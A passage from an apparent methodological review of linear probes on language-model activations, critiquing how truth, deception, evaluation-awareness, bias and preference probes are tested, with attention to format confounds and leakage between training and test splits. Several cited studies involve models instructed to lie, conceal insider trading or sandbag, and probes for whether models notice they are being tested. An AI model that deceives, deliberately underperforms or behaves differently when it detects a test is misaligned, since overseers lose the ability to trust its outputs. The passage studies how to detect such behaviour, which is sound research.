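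These probes learned from the altered wording, so the format was familiar at test time, but their scores still fell. On simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as the text became less probable to the language model. Haller and colleagues summarise the decline as a rescaled slope, where 0 would mean no effect. The slope was close to −0.45 for both the linear probe and a small neural network. Across language models, the neural network's slope ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1 70B. Translation lowered the scores sharply even though it hardly changed how probable the text was.

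Some of the drop in performance could come from the alterations, since heavy typos can hide a key word and machine translation can make mistakes. Still, the results show that a probe can do worse on reworded statements without having learned a shortcut from the original wording. Negation gave the opposite result. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, but a neural-network probe trained on negated statements did as well as before. The truth of negated statements could still be read from the model's representations, so the earlier probes failed because of what they had learned.

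One way to judge a transferred probe is to compare it with one trained on the target dataset. The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* did this with 18 datasets, eight ways of fitting a linear probe and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. For each target, it divided the transferred probe's accuracy by the best accuracy of any probe trained on that target. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the target-trained accuracy on average, and the best recovered 92.8%.

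These percentages overstate transfer because guessing alone recovers part of the target-trained probe's accuracy. If that probe scores 95% on a balanced two-choice dataset, guessing recovers 53% of its accuracy. A transferred probe that recovers 80% has an accuracy of 76%, which is 58% of the improvement over guessing. Even so, the best probes clearly transferred something. The pattern of transfer also grouped the datasets into three clusters, which matched the three papers that had introduced them, and each paper had its own style of prompt. Holding out one dataset at a time would leave others in the same style in the training data, so it may be better to hold out all the datasets from one paper together.

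### New topics in an old format

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) gives a small example of holding out subjects while keeping the same format. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject to separate lies from honest answers had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the other two.

But every lie came from a prompt that started a role-playing game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe could have succeeded on all three subjects by detecting the game. A similar worry applies to probes for evaluation awareness (whether a model detects that it is being tested) when the test prompts all look like benchmark questions.

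In another experiment, Nyoma compared activations across language models and applied a probe trained on one family of models to two others. The mean AUROC was 0.933, falling to 0.821 when the method of eliciting lies also changed. Even 0.821 is well above chance, so the probe detected more than the format of one prompt, but the perfect scores across subjects had overstated how well it would transfer. Both numbers are imprecise because there were so few facts.

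### Choosing a subspace that transfers

If a probe fails on new data because it mixes a general signal with features of its training set, restricting it to the right directions might help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training deception probes on 231 role-playing responses and testing them on three other datasets. In two of these, the model had to report or confirm whether it had used insider information in a trade. The third covered sandbagging, in which the model had instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

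The ordinary probe scored 0.706 and 0.874 on the two insider-trading datasets, reporting and confirming, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then trained new probes on each target dataset, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. These probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. The information was therefore present in directions from the role-playing data, but the original probe had not picked it up. The new scores come from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, so they may themselves be too high if responses to the same scenario appeared in both the training and test folds.

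Yoo and Skapars next built a subset of the 100 components by repeatedly adding whichever one most improved the score on labelled target examples. They still trained the probe's weights only on role-playing data. On target examples not used in the selection, AUROC rose to 0.929 for reporting, with about 15 components, and to 0.832 for sandbagging, with about 14. They conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, and they treat these scores as an upper bound because a real user wouldn't have the target labels.

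The conclusion may be too strong. For any component, the weight learned from role-playing has roughly an even chance of pointing in the right direction on the target by accident. A search through 100 components can select the ones that happen to do so, and testing on other examples from the same target would not reveal that they were right by chance. If the search had found a general deception signal, it should have selected many of the same components for all three targets. On the full target datasets, it selected 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five appeared in more than one set, compared with about four expected for random sets of those sizes.

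A selection that used no target data is better evidence. Yoo and Skapars showed another language model the role-playing examples at both extremes of each component and asked it to rate how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on reporting, most of the way from 0.706 to 0.929, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both targets, so using fewer dimensions was not enough by itself.

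Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose their probe directions without using any of the evaluation datasets. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as different characters, such as a fact-checker or a spin doctor, and averaged the activations for each character. They then used the leading principal components of these averages as three coordinates for a probe. On five deception and five sycophancy datasets, probes trained on these coordinates transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets, but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them. Some test sets had as few as 22 responses, so the results for individual pairs are uncertain, but we would expect this overall pattern if limiting probes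 to three coordinates discards features peculiar to one dataset. Cross-validation within a single dataset would measure the resulting drop in performance but miss the better transfer.

### A comparison that separates the causes

To find out why a probe fails on a new dataset, a researcher can keep the test rows fixed and change only the training data. Suppose the target dataset has both labels, and the researcher sets aside some of its sources for testing. One probe trains on all the other datasets, a second on the target's remaining sources, and a third on both. The researcher compares the probes' AUROC within the target, which isn't affected by shifts in score scale, and reports accuracy at the fixed threshold separately.

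If the target-trained probe also does badly, the concept is hard to read in this material, or there are too few examples to learn it. If the target-trained probe does well but the transferred probe doesn't, the information is there, but the direction learned from the other datasets misses it. The third probe then shows whether one direction can work for all the datasets. It should be trained on the same number of rows as the first, so that extra data doesn't explain the difference.

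A probe trained on the target dataset may score high by using shortcuts specific to that dataset. To test the effect of layout, a researcher can rewrite the target items in the style of the training datasets, keeping the content and labels unchanged, and score them with the transferred probe. If the score recovers, the layout caused the drop. If it stays low, the difference probably lies in the content. Haller and colleagues found that rewriting can make a concept harder for a probe to detect, so the comparison also needs a probe trained on rewritten items from the target's other sources.

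## The case for changing the prompts and baselines instead of the split

A probe for evaluation awareness is meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual data are benchmark questions, labelled "test", and chats with real users, labelled "real use". Benchmark questions often have answer options and a fixed layout, while chats rarely do. A probe that detects only the multiple-choice layout will do well on new questions, new topics, and even a new benchmark if it is also multiple choice. Some researchers conclude that no split can solve this problem, so they change the prompts and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features of the text.

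A small addition to the earlier algebra shows why the split doesn't matter here. Let z be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for chat format, and let f be the direction in which format moves the activation:

x = y·s + z·f + c + e.

In the usual data, z equals y in every row, so the difference-of-means probe estimates s + f. The f component helps the probe classify every test row correctly, whichever rows the researcher holds out.

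Now take a real user's request and put it into benchmark format, so that y is −1 and z is +1. The probe's average push towards the right label is

(s + f)·(s − f) = |s|² − |f|².

If format moves the activation twice as far as context does, this equals −3|s|², and the probe's score favours the wrong label even though its direction contains all of s. Failure on such prompts therefore shows that the probe relies mainly on format, but the model may still represent being tested.

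When the four combinations of context and format are equally common, f is added to the average as often as it is subtracted, so it cancels and the probe estimates s alone. If some combinations are more common than others, part of f remains unless the researcher weights all four equally.

### The claim about fifteen models

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness increases with model size according to a power law. They studied 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed a difference-of-means direction from an existing set of 203 contrasting prompts. They used it to score 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances.

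Each model's result was the distance between its best layer's AUROC and 0.5. This measure ignores the direction in which the probe ranks the prompts, so AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because small ones scored unusually high and other researchers had reported benchmark contamination in that family. They concluded that the trend can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, which is a much stronger claim than that a probe separates two sets of prompts.

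The SAD "test" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while the others are requests from real users. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts alone to tell them apart and got an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while words such as "write" and "message" indicated real use.

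Noël kept repeated prompts in the same fold. Only five of the 400 prompts were repeats, and putting copies of the same prompt in different folds would have raised the AUROC to 0.994. Leakage was therefore negligible in these data, but the confound was almost complete.

The word-count classifier's score means that any direction related to format or subject could score well on these prompts. It doesn't prove that text works better than activations, because the classifier was trained on labelled SAD prompts and the probes were not.

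### Crossing context with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset she built with both tests and real use, each in benchmark and chat format. The benchmark-format tests came from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and maths, and the chat-format tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues. The chat-format real use came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. For real use in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, select suitable ShareGPT requests and rewrite them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

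The benchmark questions were longer than the chats, with a median of 248 characters against 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and sampled the same number of chats for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. One probe trained on these two groups, as earlier studies had done. Another trained on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24:

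| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, chat format | Real use, chat format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and ordinary chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications tracked the format in every column, and results at other layers were nearly identical. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chats in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe still classified about 0% of them as tests, so it was responding to layout, not formality.

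Leakage can't explain most of the 94.5%. The rewritten requests came from chats that the probe had apparently trained on with the label "real use", and that overlap would have pushed the probe towards the right answer.

The second row is harder to interpret. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, describe it as the recovery of a genuine context signal, but they did not repeat the training. Each group of prompts has its own source, so a probe could get the same results by detecting MuTual dialogue and DeepSeek's rewriting, without detecting anything common to tests in general. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two usual groups.

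Leakage may have helped this probe as well. Devbunova used an ordinary 80/20 split and doesn't mention keeping rewritten requests in the same set as their originals. Both versions have the label "real use", so training on an original would push the probe towards the right label for its rewrite in the test set.

Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since many of the prompts look like requests a malicious user might send. Still, the four-group probe evidently doesn't recognise tests in general.

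The labels are open to question because they record where a prompt came from, not whether it looks like a test. A request rewritten with four answer options looks like an exam question, while a line of everyday dialogue may contain no sign that it belongs to a test. A perfect detector of apparent tests might therefore give much the same answers as the first probe. Devbunova's experiment shows that benchmark-against-chat data can't separate apparent tests from benchmark layout, but it doesn't establish how much the two differ.

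Nayan and colleagues gave the same four groups of prompts to a range of models and scored the models' own judgements instead of using probes. The highest AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on a set of chat transcripts but only 0.491 on these prompts, where its judgements depended mostly on the prompt's format.

Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on SAD prompts and tested them on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, although the rewording lowered one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on format. That seems too strong, since the rewording preserved meaning. Some prompts still asked about the model's situation and others were still user requests, so a probe that had learned this difference in subject would also have scored well on the reworded prompts.

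### Thirty-six ways of announcing a test

Even when the format stays the same, a researcher has to choose how to tell the model that it is in a test. To measure how much this choice matters, Noël wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and put each before the same task texts. He computed a difference-of-means direction for every pairing of an evaluation introduction with an ordinary-use one, which gave 36 directions for each model.

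Noël scored the directions on the same 400 SAD prompts, again using the best layer's distance from an AUROC of 0.5. The three pairings below share one evaluation introduction, which says human supervisors are watching the session. The models are four sizes of Qwen2.5, and the last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary-use introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
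|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher could report that evaluation awareness rises with model size, falls with it or is unrelated to it, depending on the wording they chose. An earlier study by Archit Manek found the opposite trend to Chaudhary and colleagues, and both published correlations are within this range.

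Four models are very few for a correlation, so the reversals might be noise. To test this, Noël split the SAD prompts in half and estimated each pairing's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so most of the variation between pairings was not due to the choice of SAD prompts. This check still uses the same four models, but two other families, Qwen3 with six sizes and OLMo-2 with four, also had both positive and negative correlations. Most trends were positive in all three families.

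The directions also differ between pairings. Two directions computed from the same pairing on separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from two different pairings had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Collecting more task texts or test prompts won't solve this. Noël borrowed a formula from generalizability theory, which psychologists use to find out how much a score depends on the way they measured it. With k pairings and n blocks of test items, the reliability of differences between models is

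Eρ²(k, n) = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mw²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn)).

Here σ_m² is the variance between models. The next two terms measure how much the models' relative scores change with the wording and with the items, and the last is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would mean that the differences between models stayed the same across wordings and items.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the usual design with one pairing had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because the wording term is 13.4 times the item term. Unlimited pairings with the same number of items would raise it to 0.541. Noël suggests about nine pairings if models really differ as much as published scores imply. These estimates rest on four models and are imprecise, but they still support varying the wording and reporting every score.

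Wording also matters in probes for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on identical factual statements, placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that different instructions suit different kinds of deception. Choosing the best of a set of targeted instructions for each test dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. Part of that gain must come from using the test data to choose the instructions. A single pair of instructions, selected on separate examples, reached 0.721.

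### A direction with no information about tests

A probe's score on confounded prompts needs a better baseline than 0.5. Noël built one for Manek's published directions. Manek used 204 questions, each with two versions that differed in the answer letter, and averaged the differences between their activations. Noël reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences before averaging them. The resulting direction uses the same prompts and calculation but no longer carries consistent information about being tested.

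Noël ran this control on four models with two prompt layouts, since Manek's code contained both. The control's average score was between 70% and 116% of the published score. No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the control under both layouts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the control under either layout.

An arbitrary direction can score this well because the two sets of prompts are far apart in activation space. Let δ be the difference between their average activations and Σ the covariance within each set. Along a random unit direction in d dimensions, the squared gap between the averages is |δ|²/d on average, and the variance within each set is tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all coordinates. The d cancels, so the typical separation in standard deviations is

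d′ ≈ √(|δ|² / tr(Σ)).

If both classes' scores follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) once the direction points the right way. With Noël's measurements, this formula gives a predicted AUROC of about 0.57 at a single layer, and random directions averaged about 0.60. Taking the best of 24 or more layers raises the score further.

The claim of Chaudhary and colleagues held up better than Manek's scores. After Noël subtracted the part of each score that comes from choosing the best layer, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, so the trend may be real for that particular set of prompts. But he could not run the stronger control, which would have required new activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters. A correlation of 0.60 also leaves almost two-thirds of the variance unexplained, and the trend could have been different with other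 wording.

The reason for excluding Qwen models therefore looks weaker. The small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones in 18 of Noël's 36 pairings. Contamination is a property of the model and should affect the comparison under any wording, so high scores from small models under one wording aren't enough to diagnose it.

### Matched contexts in bias probes

In Devbunova's dataset, the groups still contain different texts. A matched design avoids this by pairing each positive example with a negative one that differs only in the property of interest. Hai and Li used such a design for their bias probes. They built 340 context cells, each a sentence with a gap for a person, from 44 professions in five sentence frames each, and 20 traits and 20 activities in three frames each.

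For gender, race, religion and age, each cell contained a pair of contrasting markers, which gave 680 marked sentences per attribute. Another 680 neutral sentences used the same contexts, with words such as "person" or "individual" in place of the markers. The neutral sentences had random labels, to represent text that carries no information about the attribute.

Hai and Li grouped the folds by context cell, so all versions of a sentence frame with the same profession, trait or activity stay in one fold, including both members of a marked pair. Both labels occur equally often in every context, so random folds hardly raised the scores.

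The folds hold out contexts but not markers. Hai and Li had only eight pairs of markers per attribute, so each pair occurs in about 42 contexts, and a marker in the test set is almost always in the training set too. On the marked sentences, AUROC was 1.000 for every attribute in all six models, which a program with a list of the marker words could match. Hai and Li accept that these scores are evidence only of surface information about the marker. To support a claim about gender beyond those particular words, the split would have to hold out markers too, as in the two-factor holdout described earlier.

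### What a probe adds to the text

Some properties are hard to isolate with matched prompts. A researcher can swap "man" for "woman", but can't easily change whether a model knows an answer while leaving the question the same. The alternative is to measure how well simple features of the prompt predict the label, then credit the probe only with its improvement over that baseline.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) takes this approach with probes that read a model's activation just before it answers. The probes predict whether the model will answer correctly, refuse or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). Many question sets combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ended, so a probe can predict mistakes by detecting a recent year. Kazei's set of 784 questions includes 153 about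 obscure older facts. Qwen3-1.7B got only a third of these right, so an older date no longer implies a correct answer.

Kazei compared each probe with four baselines on the same folds. The first used the words of the question, and the second used simple numerical features of the text. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the category of question, such as "obscure". The reported margin is the best probe's accuracy minus the best baseline's.

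The probe beat the baseline at telling refusals from confabulations by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point lead on Llama 3.2 3B was within the variation between folds. When predicting correct answers on Qwen, the probe beat the baseline by 2.4 points over the whole set but did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions. Comparing the correctness probe with always guessing the more common label would have made it look more informative than it was.

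The result depends on the model and the questions. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's correctness probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points.

A small margin over the baseline can be misleading. As Kazei points out, the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four classifiers, so the margin would be slightly positive even without any signal. Kazei's folds also balance the labels but don't group questions by template, although the questions came from templated files. Templates seen in training could help the probe more than the baseline, so subtracting the baseline's score may not remove the effect of the leakage.

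No text baseline is perfect, because the activations before an answer are computed from the prompt, and a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe. It is more useful to compare the probe with features that nobody would accept as the concept itself, such as length, layout or single words. If these features predict the label as well as the probe does, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the explanation that the probe detects the concept. The model may still represent the concept, which Li and colleagues' results with invented identifiers also did not rule out.

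### Artefacts of rewriting

One objection to rewriting prompts is that it leaves traces of its own, as happened in Devbunova's experiment. In some of DeepSeek's multiple-choice versions, the model had already filled in the answer field. The usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The artefact had hidden part of the effect, but in another dataset a similar artefact could just as easily create one.

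The academic rewrites control for DeepSeek's style. DeepSeek wrote them too, yet the usual probe classified almost none of them as tests, so machine rewriting alone doesn't explain the 94.5%. This control doesn't help with the four-group probe, because DeepSeek wrote the benchmark-format prompts from real use in its training data but not the original benchmark questions. That probe could have used DeepSeek's style to reach its low error of 7.2%.

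A fairer version would have the same model rewrite every group, including benchmark questions that stay in benchmark format. The researcher could then train on rewrites from one model and test on rewrites from another. A text classifier trained to tell the groups apart would show whether traces remain. People should also check a sample of the rewrites, because a rewrite that changes the task may change the correct label.

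Hai and Li's paraphrases show that even careful templates can affect the size of a result. They had a language model reword their marked pairs and kept 208 pairs in which both markers survived. The separation between the classes fell by roughly half. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it dropped from 8.3 to 2.8 in units of within-class spread, while AUROC remained at 0.984. The templates had exaggerated the separation, but a probe could still detect it after the rewording.

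### Matched prompts and real use

Matched data can also make the task too easy. In Hai and Li's pairs every sentence contains a marker, but most real sentences mention no one's gender or religion. Suppose a share α of sentences is marked and the probe reads markers perfectly. It ranks a positive and a negative sentence correctly if at least one of them is marked, and guesses if neither is. The AUROC is therefore

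α(2 − α) + (1 − α)²/2.

This score is 1 when every sentence is marked and 0.755 when 30% are. Hai and Li's probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73 on 300-sentence mixtures with 30% marked. A perfect score on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well the same probe would do on ordinary text.

Real text also contains associations that the neutral sentences only partly remove. Hai and Li trained gender probes on marked sentences and applied them to neutral sentences about professions. The probes separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. This did not affect the main results because the labels were random. In a real collection, the stereotype might correlate with the label and raise the score even without a marker.

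These limits don't make natural data a better test of the concept. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator, but tested it on real chats against items from MASK, an honesty benchmark. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. Learning benchmark layout would not have helped the probe separate the training pairs, but a direction that happened to overlap with layout could still score well on the test.

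Heidari and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on this test. They added the direction to the activations of four models while the models wrote their answers. An automated judge then rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly the answers showed awareness of being tested. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and benchmark layout in the test set can't explain that rise. But the training pairs mention an evaluator, so the direction may simply make models more likely to talk about evaluators.

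A researcher with a practical aim may not want to remove the confound. If nearly all the tests in a stream of prompts are multiple choice, layout is a good way to find them, and a probe that doesn't use it loses useful information. In that case, a word-count classifier may do the job with less compute. A crossed or matched design is necessary when the claim is about the model's own representation, or when layout might stop predicting the label.

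Such designs also make grouping more important, because each request now has several versions that need to stay in the same fold.

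## How far scores move when paraphrases and matched pairs are kept together

Splitting paraphrases or matched pairs between the training and test sets can raise or lower a probe's score. The size of the change depends on quantities that researchers rarely know in advance, such as how much of their activations two related examples share. Several studies have scored probes both with related examples split up and with them kept together, and the differences range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points.

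### Repeated words and repeated test items

Researchers who study word meaning met this problem before probing became common. Suppose a classifier has to judge whether one thing is a kind of another, and its training pairs include dog–animal, cat–animal and horse–animal, all positive. It can learn to label every pair ending in "animal" as positive, including table–animal. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) calls this lexical memorisation. They found that supervised methods largely learned which words are typical category names, and they tested for this with splits in which training and test pairs share no words.

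Edge probing had a similar problem with repeated items. An edge probe reads a model's vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a grammatical label, such as the role a noun plays. Critics had noticed that these probes often did nearly as well on an untrained, random model as on a trained one. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (CoNLL 2023), Ray Choudhury and Kalra traced part of this to memorisation, which had raised the scores of both kinds of model and hidden a real difference between them. When they removed this and other biases from the test sets, trained models clearly beat random ones.

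Some newer studies split by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) probes for relations between two words, such as "leg" being part of "body". It divides the lemmas into training and test sets and drops every example that has one lemma from each. If "body" and "leg" are in the training set, "bodies" and "legs" can't appear in the test set.

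*Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) studies phrases such as "day to day" in an older language model. If "day to day" is in the training set, the test set can contain "week to week" but not another sentence with "day to day". The study also keeps at most 20 sentences per noun so that a few common phrases don't dominate. A control probe stayed near chance, as expected when it can't reuse labels it learned for particular words.

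Such precautions prevent a leak without showing how large it would have been. Measuring it requires a score from each kind of split.

### A corrected study of human preference

The largest differences come from Kirin's study of human preference, now in a third version dated November 2026. It uses conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Each conversation has two alternative final replies, and a person has marked one as better. The language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, and each pass is called a loop. The probes take as input activations averaged over the tokens of a conversation.

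Version 1 used two linear probes. The relational probe used the difference between the activations for the two replies and picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. The single-response probe classified each reply separately as preferred or rejected and was right only 21.75% of the time. Version 1 concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply.

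Both probes had been tested on rows closely related to their training rows. For the relational probe, each pair supplied two rows with opposite labels, the difference Δ between the preferred and rejected replies and its negative, −Δ. A random split by row often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Because the probe had no constant term, fitting one row correctly also gave it the right answer for the other. Version 1 had cited this symmetry as a safeguard.

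The small sample probably inflated version 1's score further. The score came from 1,000 examples, while each activation had 2,048 numbers. With fewer examples than numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. If three-quarters of the test examples had a mirror image in training, and the probe got all of those right because it had fitted their mirror images, but only 61% of the rest, its accuracy would be about 90%. A score of 84.5% is therefore unsurprising even for a probe that detects little about preference.

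Version 2 split the data by pair, and version 3 also corrected how the probes read long conversations:

| Version | Split | Loops read | Text kept | Identical inputs | Relational probe | Single-response probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By row | Last | No record | No record | 84.5% | 21.75% |
| 2 | By pair | All four | First 384 tokens | Counted as errors | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| 3 | By pair | All four | Last 384 tokens | Half credit | 60.6% | 54.3% |
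| 3 | By pair | Last | Last 384 tokens | Half credit | 61.5% | 54.9% |

The rise from 56.5% to 60.6% comes from how version 2 handled test pairs with identical inputs, not from leakage. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, and version 2 cut conversations off at 384 tokens, which sometimes removed that reply. Of the 8,000 test pairs, 649 (8.1%) had identical inputs, 615 because the cut had removed the difference and 34 because the full texts were the same. The relational probe outputs exactly zero for such pairs, and version 2 counted a zero as an error.

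Giving those 649 pairs half credit, as for a coin toss, raises the score from 56.5% to 60.6%. Keeping the end of each conversation instead of the beginning gave the same score after rounding. Anyone who compared only versions 1 and 2 would therefore attribute to leakage about four points that came from counting ties as errors.

On the last loop, the closest comparison, the relational probe's score fell by 23 points. The two scores don't come from different splits of the same data, because the later probes trained on 32,000 pairs. But more training data should raise a probe's score on new pairs, so it can't easily explain the fall. Splitting version 1's small sample by pair would probably have given a score below 61.5%, so the leak may have raised the score on that sample by more than 23 points.

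The single-response probe's score moved in the other direction, rising from 21.75% to 54.9%. Its rows were individual replies, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in training. Partners shared a whole conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. If the other 26% of test replies scored about 55%, the probe was right on only about 10% of those with a partner in training. The truncation problem hardly affected this probe, whose score on all four loops was 54.2% in version 2 and 54.3% in version 3.

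One leak raised the relational score and the other lowered the single-response score, and the resulting 63-point gap was the evidence for version 1's main claim. When Kirin used both corrected probes to rank the same pairs, the relational probe got 61.5% right and the single-response probe 60.8%, a difference of 0.7 points (95% interval −0.2 to 1.7).

A linear probe cannot distinguish comparing two replies from scoring each one separately. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two replies and w is the probe's weight vector, then w·(h₁ − h₂) = w·h₁ − w·h₂, so scoring the difference is the same as scoring each reply and subtracting. Kirin also compared two small nonlinear networks, one that scored each reply separately and one that read both together. They picked the preferred reply in 64.9% and 65.6% of pairs, respectively. Under a rule fixed before the test, that gap was too uncertain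 to count either way.

The most striking number in version 1, a larger trained evaluator's 95.2% accuracy at picking the preferred reply, came from a different mistake. The test always showed the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. In a rerun it scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 64.7%. Splitting by pair would not have revealed this, since the test pairs were already separate from the training pairs.

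### Two versions of one question

Yen's study of conflicts between a text and a model's memory offers a cleaner comparison, because the layer and the data source stay the same. The probe's training data came from NQ-Swap, a set of questions with supporting passages. Each example has two versions, one with the real answer in the passage and one with a false answer of the same type, such as a different person's name. Using 852 rows, Yen trained a logistic regression to predict the version from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activation at the last token of the prompt.

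The accuracies given earlier, 24.4% with a row-level split and 56% with both versions kept together, come from layer 8. The first is close to the 26% that the simple model gives for 400 matched pairs and an effective dimension of 200. This agreement is partly luck, because the effective dimension was only an illustration, a logistic regression isn't a difference of means, and a random split leaves some test rows without a partner in training.

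The same leak seems to matter less where the activations carry more information about the conflict. At layer 20, accuracy averaged 88% over 20 random splits that kept examples together. The row-level split had also ranked that layer first, so a strong signal can apparently outweigh the push towards the partner's label. This can make the leak hard to notice in a strong result, even though it can reverse a weak one.

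Yen then tested both probes on separate data, where no test row had a paraphrase or matched partner in the training set. The new task was to find claims in which the model had replaced a date in a biography with one it had memorized. At layer 20, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.87 to 0.94 for the probe from the row-level split and 0.77 to 0.86 for the probe from the grouped split.

Leakage into the test set can't explain this gap. The two probes were trained on different rows, and across 20 training splits the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the layer. The change in held-out accuracy at layer 8 is therefore weak evidence of how well either probe would transfer.

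### Different forms of one word

Grouping can also have a modest effect. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in a language model's vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by that token's vector. These vectors are weights, but a probe can read them in the same way as activations.

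The probes predicted whether a token belonged to a category such as animals. The 35 categories came from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The vocabulary contains several forms of many words, such as "dog" with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and these forms nearly always have the same label. In a random split by token, 1,199 of the 3,249 positive test tokens (37%) had another form of the same word in the training set.

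He and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a probe labels correctly. For the fully trained Pythia-160M, the median across categories was 0.874 when they split by token and 0.841 when they kept all forms of a word together. With four other random seeds, the typical category lost about 0.04. In the larger Pythia-1B, the median fell by 0.060.

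The effect on the tokens that had relatives is larger than these averages. Those tokens make up 37% of the positives, and the positives count for half of balanced accuracy. If grouping changed only the share of those tokens that the probe found, a loss of 0.04 in balanced accuracy would mean that this share fell by about 22 percentage points.

One category, nouns for relations, had 24 tokens that came from only 14 words. Under the grouped split, the probe stayed at chance (0.500) on this category throughout the language model's training, so its success under the ungrouped split came entirely from training on other forms of the test words.

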